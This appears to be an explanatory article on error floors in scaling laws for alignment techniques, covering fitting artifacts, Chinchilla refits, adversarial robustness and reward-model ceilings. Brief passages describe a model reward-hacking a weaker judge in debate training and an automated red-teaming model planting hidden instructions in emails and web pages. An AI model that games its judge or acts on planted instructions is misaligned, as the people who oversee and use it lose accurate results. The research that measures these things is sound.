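# Error Floors in AI Alignment Techniques That More Compute Does Not Remove

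## What an error floor is

An error floor is the error that remains as one named resource, such as computing power ("compute"), grows without limit while the method and everything else stay fixed. Error floors matter in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because many alignment techniques fail less often when developers train a larger model, collect more examples or use more compute. If a technique fails 5% of the time today, whether a hundred times more compute would fix it depends on how much of that 5% more compute can remove at all. Anyone whose safety plan relies on scaling has to make an assumption about that share.

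Researchers approach the question with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to measurements and then use to predict error from model size, data or compute. The simplest scaling law with a floor is

L(x) = A·x^(−a) + E

x is the amount of the resource, L(x) is the error at that amount, and E is the floor. The term A·x^(−a) is the reducible error, the part that shrinks as x grows. A is its size when x = 1, and the exponent a sets how fast it shrinks. Zhao and Ren (2026) show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that each tenfold increase in x multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−a), and that halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as much of the resource.

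Suppose today's compute is x = 1, a = 0.3, and 2 of the 5 percentage points are floor while the other 3 are reducible. Each tenfold increase in compute then roughly halves the reducible part. The first increase lowers the failure rate by 1.5 points, and the next three lower it by 0.75, 0.38 and 0.19. A hundred times more compute brings the failure rate to 2.75%, and no amount brings it below 2%. The table compares this technique with two hypothetical ones that have no floor.

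| Compute, relative to today | Floor of 2%, a = 0.3 | No floor, a = 0.3 | No floor, a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 10 | 3.50% | 2.51% | 4.46% |
| 100 | 2.75% | 1.26% | 3.97% |
| 1,000 | 2.38% | 0.63% | 3.54% |
| 10,000 | 2.19% | 0.32% | 3.15% |

The technique in the last column improves slowly. Its error would eventually reach zero, but halving it takes about a million times more compute, so a developer with an ordinary budget might well conclude that it has stopped improving. Its error also stays higher than that of the technique with the floor until compute has grown by a factor of about eighty million. A small exponent can therefore be a bigger practical problem than a low floor, and it is hard to tell the two apart from a few noisy measurements.

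Some errors fall and then rise again, and the formula cannot describe those. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. The reward kept rising, but accuracy on problems outside the training set climbed to about 73% and then declined, because the model was learning to produce wrong solutions that the weaker model accepted. The error at peak accuracy is not a floor, because more training increases it. Stopping at the peak would help, but finding it requires the true answers, and developers who had those would not need the weaker model's verdicts.

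### The constant in language-model loss

The constant E entered AI research through the study of prediction error, mainly in language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that follows. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because a human writer could have continued the text in several ways. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) expresses expected loss as the sum of the text's entropy, meaning its inherent unpredictability, and the "excess entropy" that comes from the model's shortcomings. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) called these parts "irreducible loss" and "reducible loss". *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, gave the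 best-known version, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is model size and D is the amount of training text, and interpreted E as the entropy of natural text.

That reading assumes, as Henighan and colleagues had to, that an infinitely large model with unlimited data would match the true distribution exactly. In 2020 they could not yet get a meaningful estimate of the entropy of language. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) studied artificial sequences with known true probabilities. For a predictor that counts how often one item follows another, the constant there is exactly the entropy. Natural language has no such true probabilities to consult, so in their view its entropy has no intrinsic definition. The fitted constant also depends on the set-up. Refitting the Chinchilla measurements gave them 1.82, while their own two-layer models, which processed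 at most 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, gave 2.80 on a different body of text.

A floor in one measure does not imply a floor in another. When Henighan and colleagues retrained image-generating models to classify images, classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had nearly levelled off.

### A floor belongs to a resource

Error can stop falling as one resource increases but still fall readily as another does. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports an example from speech recognition. A network with 1.7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, stopped improving after about 170 hours of recorded speech. A network with 6 million parameters stopped at about 860 hours, and one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for longer. Someone who studied only the smallest network would have found a floor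 in data that a larger network would have removed. Zhao and Ren show the same pattern in Pythia, a public family of language models. The small models plateau as training text increases, while the 12-billion-parameter model keeps improving. This is why Barkeshli and colleagues write the constant with a subscript naming the resource they hold fixed.

Averages can also mislead, because average error can fall while models barely improve on some questions. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models that answer questions about images, varying both the size of the model and the amount of image detail it received. They followed each question through each model series, 19,890 cases in all. In 30.7% of the cases, the models were right less than a fifth of the time across all settings, and the probability they gave to the correct option rose by only 0.014 between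 the lowest and highest quarters of compute. In the middle group, which did respond to scale, it rose by 0.239. Yet most of the floors fitted to whole categories of question were near zero. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the data don't show how a much larger one would perform.

### Five causes

Part of a floor may be Bayes error, the lowest error that any predictor could reach with the information it has. Bayes error is relative too, since more information can lower it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) divides the shortfall from perfect reliability into two parts. More input can remove the part that comes from missing facts, such as the result of a test that a doctor could still order. It cannot remove the part that comes from matters of taste with no fixed value, as in creative writing. A fitted E need not equal the Bayes error.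 *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (2021) found that E also depended on how much data was available and on how far the training task differed from the test task. Five causes account for most of the floors that come up in alignment research, and several can act at once.

Ambiguous or noisy targets are the most familiar source of an error floor. Someone who prefers one of two restaurants on Monday may prefer the other on Thursday, so the same prediction can't be right both times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI responses and repeated the exercise three days later. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every pair had the same odds and the two sessions were independent, people would be choosing their usual favourite 80% of the time, and a perfect predictor would still get 20% of single choices wrong. If people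 always chose the same response in some pairs and chose at random in the rest, it would get 32% wrong. Ten people are far too few to establish the exact figure, but a floor of this kind would be large, and a bigger model would not lower it.

A method may also be unable to represent the answer, just as a flat map of the globe distorts some distances however carefully the cartographer draws it. The small speech networks had this problem, which more capacity or a different design fixes. In a related case, the method could represent the answer but training fails to find it. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) examined an artificial task in which one network learns from another, and traced the plateau in error to this failure. The thesis calls the finding "quite embarrassing (and encouraging)", since it implies that better training could still lower the error a good deal.

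Supervision that contains too little information limits what an AI system can learn from it. Someone who knows only that a friend praised ten films can't work out whether that friend likes opera, however long they think about it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit of this sort in an idealised model where developers improve an AI system using M comparisons between responses. However hard they optimise, the gain cannot exceed a quantity that grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises that limit by only about 40%. The limit is therefore an error floor that more optimisation cannot remove, although more data can lower it very slowly.

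An answer can take too much computation to find or check even when all the necessary information is present. For example, an auditor cannot verify ten years of receipts in one afternoon, even if none are missing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) formalizes this with "time-bounded entropy", the amount of a dataset that remains unpredictable to an observer with a given amount of compute. Text encrypted with a good cipher looks like noise unless the reader has enough time to find its structure. More examples do not help much with this kind of error. More compute helps if it goes to whoever has to find or check the answer, but the amount needed may be more than anyone can obtain.

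Errors in the test produce a floor that has nothing to do with the method. Even a model that answers every question correctly loses marks where the answer key is wrong. Correcting the test lowers this floor without any change to the model. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 cases from three sets of physics questions drawn from public sources, and attributed 148 of them to the questions or the automatic grading and four to the models. Alignment data has the same problem. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a check of 450 suspicious pairs out of 8,552 in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of human preferences between AI responses. An AI reviewer judged 191 of the labels wrong, but reviewers from three different companies agreed on only 38, so the size of this floor is uncertain.

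### Four techniques and their errors

A reward model scores responses. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI picks the better of two responses. Under the usual training formula, only the difference between two scores is meaningful, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by fresh comparisons rather than by its raw scores. The error is the share of those comparisons in which the rejected response gets the higher score. Some studies instead report a loss computed from the same comparisons. *WorldPM* (2025) did so for models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the loss fell with size on tests with well-defined answers but showed no clear trend on subjective ones.

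A language model turns each token it reads into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, used to look inside the model, that rebuilds one of these lists from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will correspond to something a person can recognise. The error is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one, usually measured relative to the error of always guessing the average. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that their scaling laws fitted substantially better with a constant term, though it had not been clear to them beforehand why there should be one.

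Automated red-teaming uses AI models to search for inputs that make another model misbehave. The error is the attack success rate, which can be measured per attempt or per scenario, where an attacker may try repeatedly and one success is enough. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that plants hidden instructions in the emails, files and web pages that another model reads. The attacking model succeeded in 84% of test scenarios against the older GPT-5.1. For the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports that 0.05% of the attacking model's direct attacks succeed, measured per attempt. Even a low rate per attempt can add up over many attempts. If attempts were independent, a thousand of them at 0.05% each would give a 39% chance of at least one success.

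Debate is a method in which AI models argue before a judge, usually a weaker model or a human, who decides which claim or answer to accept. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one player proposes a solution to a mathematics problem, a critic argues that the solution is wrong, and a weaker model that stays fixed during training gives the verdict. The first player can give a wrong answer and the judge can reach a wrong verdict, and the rates of these two errors need not rise or fall together. Researchers can count both errors because the mathematics problems have an answer key.

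## How to tell a floor from a fitting artifact

A fitting artifact is an apparent floor that comes from the chosen formula, the fitting procedure or a narrow range of measurements, when the technique itself has no floor. A developer who mistakes an artifact for a real floor may give up on a technique that more compute would have improved. Dismissing a real floor as an artifact may lead the developer to keep buying compute that no longer helps.

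### Why E is hard to estimate

The floor E is the error that would remain with an infinite amount of the resource, so it has to be extrapolated. Researchers measure the error at a handful of amounts x, choose a formula such as A·x^(−a) + E, and fit A, a and E to the measurements. The estimate of E depends on the estimate of the exponent a, because a higher floor that the error approaches quickly can fit the same points about as well as a lower floor that it approaches slowly.

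A floor appears in the measurements as a bend. If error follows A·x^(−a) with no floor, it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With a floor E, the steepness of the line at any point is a·(1 − E/L), where L is the error, so the line flattens as L falls towards E. Other things can also bend the line, which is the main reason fitted floors mislead.

The curve 0.2 + 0.8x^(−0.5) has a floor of 0.2, while the curve 0.76x^(−0.545) + 0.24x^(−0.02) has no floor and approaches zero as x grows.

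| x | Curve with a floor | Curve without a floor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 10 | 0.453 | 0.446 | −1.6% |
| 100 | 0.280 | 0.281 | +0.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.225 | 0.227 | +0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.208 | 0.205 | −1.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.203 | 0.192 | −5.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.182 | −9.1% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.200 | 0.159 | −20.7% |

The curves agree within 2% at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ordinary sampling noise is at least that large. For an error rate of 20%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 test cases, which is 2% of the rate, and 1.3 points on 1,000 test cases, which is more than 6% of the rate.

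The curve without a floor looks as if it has one because it is the sum of a part that shrinks quickly and a part that barely shrinks. By x = 1,000 the quick part has almost gone, and the slow part falls by only about 4.5% with each tenfold increase in x. A technique could behave like this if more compute soon fixed its common mistakes but did little to fix a few persistent ones.

Whether the error has a floor matters for claims about what is impossible, but less for a developer's budget. The curve without a floor does not reach an error of 0.1 until x is about 10^19, which nobody could pay for, so in both cases it makes sense to look for a better method.

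### What refits of language-model scaling laws found

Language-model loss has the largest and best-measured scaling experiments in AI, so it shows how well researchers can estimate E under good conditions. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the best-known estimate, which comes from the Chinchilla paper's formula for loss, E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Without the original data, they read each training run's model size and compute from the position of its dot on a published chart, and its loss from the dot's colour. This gave them 240 runs after they dropped five outliers. Their best fit put E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1.69 in the Chinchilla paper.

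They traced the mismatch to two mistakes. First, the program that fitted the constants stopped too early because the Chinchilla team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of adding it up. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this. Second, the paper rounded its constants for print. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a dataset of 100 billion tokens.

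Early stopping also made one of the Chinchilla paper's estimates look too precise. The paper gave a range of only 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent for how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and the Chinchilla team probably had fewer than 500. Researchers usually get such ranges by refitting the formula many times to random resamples of their data. Here the program stopped so early in each refit that the constants hardly moved from their starting values, which made the results nearly identical across resamples.

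A shift of 0.12 in E is large relative to the loss that scaling can still remove, though small relative to a total loss of about 2. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the estimated reducible loss is about 0.23 with the original constants and about 0.16 with the refitted ones. This drop of nearly a third comes from a difference in how the curve was fitted.

How researchers count a model's parameters can also change E. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts could be read in ways that differed by up to 15%, but that this hardly affected the fit. Multiplying all the counts by a constant also had little effect, because A absorbs the change. But when they added or subtracted the same number of parameters, up to about 40 million, for every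 model, E moved from 1.565 at one extreme to 1.897 at the other. A fixed number changes small models' counts by a much larger factor than large models' counts, which bends the curve. Including or excluding the parameters that store a model's vocabulary changes the counts in this way.

#### Leaving the constant out

Omitting the constant E can mislead just as badly. Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without it. Leaving it out changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and made the fit's mean squared error almost ten times larger. Without the constant, the formula can match the flattening at the largest models only by making the whole curve shallower, so it understates how quickly the reducible part of the loss shrinks.

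This is good evidence that a straight line on logarithmic axes does not describe these models, but weaker evidence for a floor. The curve with a floor has three adjustable parameters and the straight line has two, so the curve will always fit the six points at least as closely. The comparison also did not include a curve that bends but has no floor.

#### A formula that makes the floor almost vanish

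Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, did try a differently bent curve. The Chinchilla formula treats model size N and data D as if they acted independently. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. They fitted both versions to Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs, and to 134 runs of their own. On the Farseer runs, the new formula gave k = 0.41 and lowered the estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03. On their own runs, it lowered the estimate from 1.75 to 1.14. The new formula also predicted better. For the largest held-out runs in their own collection, its average error was 0.7%, against 5.2% for the Chinchilla formula.

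They do not conclude that language has almost no floor. A power below 1 makes the reducible part shrink more slowly. With unlimited data, the exponent for model size on the Farseer runs is α·k, or about 0.13, compared with 0.27 in the Chinchilla formula. A slowly shrinking term can produce flattening that the Chinchilla formula can fit only with a larger constant. None of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data show the total loss but not how much of it is permanent.

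The error bars on E don't include the uncertainty from the choice of formula. Across repeated fits to different portions of the Farseer runs, E was 0.45 ± 0.01 under one formula and 0.03 ± 0.02 under the other. These ranges are far apart, and each shows only how much E would vary if its formula were right.

The original Chinchilla runs are a milder case, with k at 0.77 and E falling only from 1.91 to 1.85. Still, careful fits to roughly the same runs have given values for E of 1.82, 1.85 and 1.91. That spread of 0.09 is more than half the reducible loss of a 70-billion-parameter model, as calculated from Besiroglu and colleagues' constants.

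#### Fitting the shape without the floor

Videau and colleagues also tested a way to keep E from distorting the other constants, which they call dominated-pair fitting. It has four steps:

1. Find every pair of runs in which one run had at least as large a model and at least as much data as the other, and reached a lower loss.
2. Subtract the lower loss from the higher one. Both losses contain the same E, so it cancels.
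3. Adjust A, B, α, β and k until the formula matches these differences as closely as possible.
4. For each run, subtract the reducible loss that the formula now predicts from the measured loss. The median of what remains is the estimate of E.

In the two-curve example, the curve with a floor falls from 1 to 0.28 between x = 1 and x = 100. This drop of 0.72 would be the same if the floor were 0.1 or 0.3.

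For the largest held-out runs, the Chinchilla formula's error fell from 2.5% to 0.8% on Farseer and from 5.2% to 3.7% on their own collection. But its predictions for larger amounts of data on Farseer got worse. The coupled formula did not improve consistently, and its error on the largest Farseer runs rose from 1.6% to 5.9% when it was fitted only to the runs that used the least compute.

The procedure cannot settle whether a floor exists, because step 4 depends on the shape found in step 3. Between x = 1 and x = 1,000, the curve with a floor falls by 0.775 and the curve without one by 0.773. Taking differences between measurements adds no information about the far end of the curve.

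#### Many answers that fit almost equally well

The disagreements so far have come from mistakes or different formulas, but Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found in *Ambiguous Fits* that disagreements remain even when everyone uses the same formula and fits it almost perfectly. Very different values of A, a and E can fit the data nearly equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, a statistician's name for many models explaining the same data about equally well.

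To find all the good fits instead of one, the method divides the possible values of the constants into boxes. For each box, it computes the smallest mismatch that any values inside could achieve. If that mismatch is larger than the best fit's so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats. This gives a guaranteed range for what every near-best fit predicts at a larger scale.

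In their main illustration, they generated ten artificial measurements with 2% noise, at amounts of compute from 10^17 to 10^21 operations, and fitted the usual formula with a constant. Two fits whose mismatches with the data differed by less than 0.12% differed by a factor of 74.6 in how much compute they predicted for reaching a certain loss. At 3 × 10^23 operations, 300 times the largest amount in the data, the predicted loss ranged from 0.12 to 0.24 among fits whose mismatch was within 1% of the best fit's.

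The true curve behind the artificial data is a power law with no floor. Its exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10^18 operations. At 3 × 10^23 operations it gives a loss of about 0.045, far below the whole range of predictions. The fitted formula can bend only if E is positive, so the fit represented the change of slope as a floor. A guaranteed range covers every good fit of the chosen formula, but it may not contain the true loss if the formula is wrong.

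Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. Their work on real training runs is more worrying. They fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way to four published collections of runs, including those from Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. The resulting curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for the same loss. Part of that spread came from the standard procedure missing the best fit, by 2% to 180% depending on the collection. Each collection has between 81 and 149 runs, while many alignment studies fit a curve to fewer than ten.

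### A limit that came partly from the test

Errors in the test can also produce a fitted floor. The best-documented example comes from image recognition and uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. An attacker tries to make a model misclassify a picture by changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is usually hard to notice. In 2024 the best models correctly classified nearly all unaltered pictures but only about 71% of attacked ones. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked whether more scale would close the gap.

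The researchers used adversarial training, which attacks the training pictures too, so that the model learns to resist. They varied the model from 6 million to 316 million parameters, the training set from 5 million to 100 million artificial pictures, and the realism of those pictures across seven settings of the programs that generated them. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which both the data term and the floor could change with the quality of the pictures. The fitted formula predicted the results for two held-out sets of pictures well.

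The fit implied that earlier researchers had trained models that were too large on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues corrected for this and raised the record to 73.7%. But the fit also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfectly realistic pictures. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

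An extrapolation from 74% to 90% proves little by itself, for the reasons above. This study is valuable because the researchers also looked at the pictures their best model had misclassified, which were 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, labelled all of these. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 pictures were invalid, because the attack had changed what they appeared to show. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them.

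If we assume people get all the other 7,371 pictures right, their average accuracy is 90.5%, very close to the fitted limit. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack targeted the model rather than people, the three people worked on the study, and the limit itself is uncertain. The 727 invalid pictures are a firmer result because they don't depend on a fitted curve. They make up 7.3% of the test, so even a model that labeled every picture as people do would lose about seven points.

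Removing the invalid pictures raised the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5% without any change to the model, and raised the estimated human score to 96.5%. The model still gets about a fifth of the valid pictures wrong, and those errors come from the model itself. More scale would reduce some of them, but would take a very large amount of compute.

The test may also get harder to pass as models improve. Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust models fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. A robust model has learned to ignore meaningless changes, so an attacker has to alter what the picture shows. The share of invalid pictures could therefore rise with model quality, and a fixed list of 727 would go out of date.

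Later work suggests the same, though the evidence is thin. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) re-examined a defence that other researchers had reported breaking almost completely. Their attack had changed the pictures more than the rules allow. With the proper limit, the defence kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes. The paper also reports that when an audience saw two successfully attacked pictures and a short list of classes, most people mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two pictures are only anecdotal evidence, but they challenge the assumption that changes of this size never alter what a picture shows.

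*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites the CIFAR-10 result as evidence that scale alone does not fully solve adversarial robustness, at least for images. The problem was still open when *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argued that any solution requires resolving a deeper mismatch between models and people.

The CIFAR-10 case therefore supports the claim that this kind of adversarial training has an error floor that larger models and more training data do not remove. The evidence is a fitted curve and a small human study. About seven percentage points of the floor come from the test itself, and allowing only attacks that leave the object recognisable would lower the floor.

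### Seven tests for a floor

No single test can establish a floor, but several together can show that one is likely and where it comes from. The seven tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive.

**Comparing formulas with and without a floor** takes no new experiments. The comparison should include formulas that bend without levelling off, such as a sum of two power laws, and very slow ones, such as the square-root-logarithmic growth that turns up in reward optimisation. It can show that a plain power law is wrong, but not that there is a floor if a bent formula without one fits equally well. Barkeshli and colleagues compared their power laws with exponential curves and found that, as data grew, the power laws' squared mismatch was 50 to 100 times smaller. But both formulas included a constant, so the result concerns how the error approaches its limit and leaves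 open whether it has one. Similarly, the strength of the evidence for the constant that Gao and colleagues found in sparse autoencoder fits depends on which alternatives they tried.

Researchers can test a formula by holding out the largest runs, fitting it to the rest, and checking its predictions. This exposes formulas that match the runs they were fitted to but fail on larger ones. In the experiments of Videau and colleagues, the Chinchilla formula explained more than 99% of the variation inside the measured range, but its predictions outside that range were off by several percent. Zhao and Ren recommend repeating runs with different random seeds and looking for a pattern in the errors. If the formula predicts too much loss for every large run, and the error grows with run size, its floor is probably too high. A correct prediction supports the formula only up to the size of the held-out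 run. In the two-curve example, either curve fitted up to x = 1,000 would be off by at most 1.6% at x = 10,000, whichever curve was true.

**Widening the range.** In the same example, the curves don't differ by 5% until x = 100,000, a hundred times beyond the original data. Extending the range downwards takes less compute, but it can introduce another artifact. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models depend heavily on training settings such as the learning rate. With only 4 combinations of settings tried at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and it took 256 to get an accurate one. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. Trying the same small number of combinations at every size will therefore raise the small models' error most. This makes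 the curve too steep at the start, and the flatter stretch that follows can look like a floor in the fit. A wider range can rule out a proposed floor if error drops below it, but a flat stretch can't show that error stays flat beyond the data.

**E is best reported as an interval**, because a single estimate doesn't show how uncertain it is. Resampling the runs and refitting gives a basic interval, as long as the program runs to completion each time. The box-splitting method of Mlodozeniec and Frei could give a stricter one by listing every value of E that fits nearly as well as the best. For an error rate, an interval that includes zero means that the data are compatible with there being no floor. A result already achieved gives an upper limit, since no floor can lie above it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), for example, does its calculations with both an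 extrapolated E of 0.593 bits per byte of text and the 0.638 achieved by the best public model in its comparison. These intervals all assume that the formula is right, so it makes sense to report one for each formula that fits.

**Researchers can measure the noise ceiling independently.** This ceiling is the best score that the Bayes error allows. They can estimate it by asking people to label the same items twice, checking the answer key, or using artificial data with known probabilities. For prediction loss, Majumdar shows that the Bayes error is the entropy of the answer given the input. If the fitted floor matches that entropy, the model has nothing left to learn from the input. If the floor is well above it, something other than noise is limiting the method. If the floor is below it, the fit must be wrong, since no predictor can do that well. However, the ceiling is also an estimate,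 and it depends on who labels the items and what they see. Two uncertain numbers can also agree by chance, so the closeness of 90% and 90.5% in the CIFAR-10 study is only suggestive.

A researcher can test a suspected cause of a floor by varying it. If noisy labels produce the floor, adding more noise should raise it by a predictable amount. Suppose each question on a test has two possible answers and the researcher flips a random share p of the answer key. A model with true error e will then show an error of e·(1 − 2p) + p, so flipping 10% of the key turns 5% into 14%. If the measured floor moves as predicted, the researcher understands how that cause affects it. Bartoldson and colleagues did something similar with the realism of their training pictures. Their fitted floor in the loss was 0.56 for one of their best generators and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect one, so most of the floor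 would remain even with perfect pictures. An experiment like this shows that a cause can move the floor, but not that it accounts for the rest of it. Each setting also needs its own full curve, because the change may affect A and the exponent as well.

**Changing the method** can show whether a floor belongs to the method. If a new method gets below the old floor with the same information and the same test, the floor belonged to the old method. This is the most useful outcome because it also solves the problem. Lower error at the sizes tested isn't enough to show this, because the new method may shrink only the reducible part of the error and leave E unchanged, in which case the two curves will converge at larger scale. Failure to get below the floor is harder to interpret, since the methods tried may share a weakness that another method would not have. Sometimes the only change that works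 is to the task. Where part of a task is a matter of taste, Majumdar advises removing that part from what the model has to do. This lowers the measured error, but someone still has to make those judgements.

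## Predicting human preferences when people disagree

Developers train reward models on people's choices between responses, and people often choose differently. The *WorldPM* experiment, by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, appears to show an error floor. Its reward models got better with scale at recognising correct answers, but not at predicting which responses people like.

### The WorldPM experiment

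The researchers collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where readers vote answers up or down. They treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They then trained versions of the Qwen2.5 language model with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using every pair only once per model.

The difference between the scores of two responses, r_A and r_B, determines the probability that a rater will prefer response A:

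P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The loss for a pair, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. A model that always assigns 50% has a loss of 0.69 nats.

| Kind of test | What the model has to recognise | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Well-written responses that contain an error or miss the point | Loss fell as a power law at all three sizes |
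| Objective | Correct answers in maths, code, science and instruction following | No improvement at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, steady improvement at 72 billion |
| Subjective | The response that a person or GPT-4 preferred | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every size |

The subjective tests used three sets of raters: users of Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare responses from two AI models), trained annotators who followed written guidelines, and GPT-4. The models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters did about equally well on these tests.

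The WorldPM team suspected that style was hiding the benefits of scale. As the models grew and were trained on more data, their scores depended less on the length and formatting of a response. Raters who like long, heavily formatted responses would then disagree with the better models more often. To check this, the team predicted each choice from a weighted sum of the difference in the two responses' scores and their differences in length, lists, headings and bold text, using the weights that best fit the raters' choices.

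With this correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion-parameter model on the human-labelled tests, but not on GPT-4's choices. More training data still did not help, which the paper calls an open question. The correction made little difference on the trained annotators' test, where the loss had also stopped falling. Style therefore explains some of why larger models did not help, but not why more data did not. Overconfidence is also an unlikely explanation, because the fitted weights rescale the scores.

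### The ceiling that disagreement sets

Disagreement between raters is another possible cause of an error floor. Suppose a share p of raters prefers response A, and the test records one random rater's choice. A prediction of A is correct with probability p, and a prediction of B is correct with probability 1 − p, so the best possible accuracy is max(p, 1 − p).

For the loss, a model that gives A a probability of q has an expected loss of −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q). This is lowest when q = p, where it equals the entropy of p:

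H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

The table shows the results of these formulas for a test in which 95% of raters favour the same response in half of the pairs and 60% do in the other half.

| Pairs | Best accuracy | Lowest loss (nats) | Chance that two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% favour one response | 95% | 0.20 | 90.5% |
| 60% favour one response | 60% | 0.67 | 52% |
| Half of each | 77.5% | 0.44 | 71% |

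No reward model that sees only the question and the two responses could get more than 77.5% of this test right on average. Neither more parameters nor more training data would change that.

Changing what the model has to predict would raise the ceiling. If the test recorded the majority choice of five raters for each pair, the ceiling would rise to 84%, and with 101 raters it would be about 99%. The raters would disagree as much as before, but the model would only have to predict what most people prefer.

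#### How often raters agree

Studies often report how often two raters agree, which differs from the ceiling on a model's accuracy. If a share p of raters prefer the first item in a pair, two raters agree on that pair with probability p² + (1 − p)². *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels. Its model reached 65.7%, so the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs.

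Given 71.4% agreement between experts, the highest accuracy a model could reach against one random expert is between 71.4% and about 83%. This ceiling is 71.4% if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and about 83% if they split in the same proportion on every pair. The model could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 17 points below the ceiling.

Small panels can make the ceiling look too high. *TASTE* (2026) had five raters compare each pair of AI-generated graphic designs, and uses the average share who backed the majority choice, 74.1%, as one of its ceilings. But five people choosing at random would produce an average majority of 69%, because one side always gets at least three votes. The ceiling for predicting a new rater must therefore be lower than 74.1%.

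Agreement also depends heavily on what people are judging. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair of responses. Raters preferred different responses overall in 45.6% of pairs, but gave fully consistent answers about which response was less harmful in 87.1%. The experts who compared research reports agreed most on law and least on the arts.

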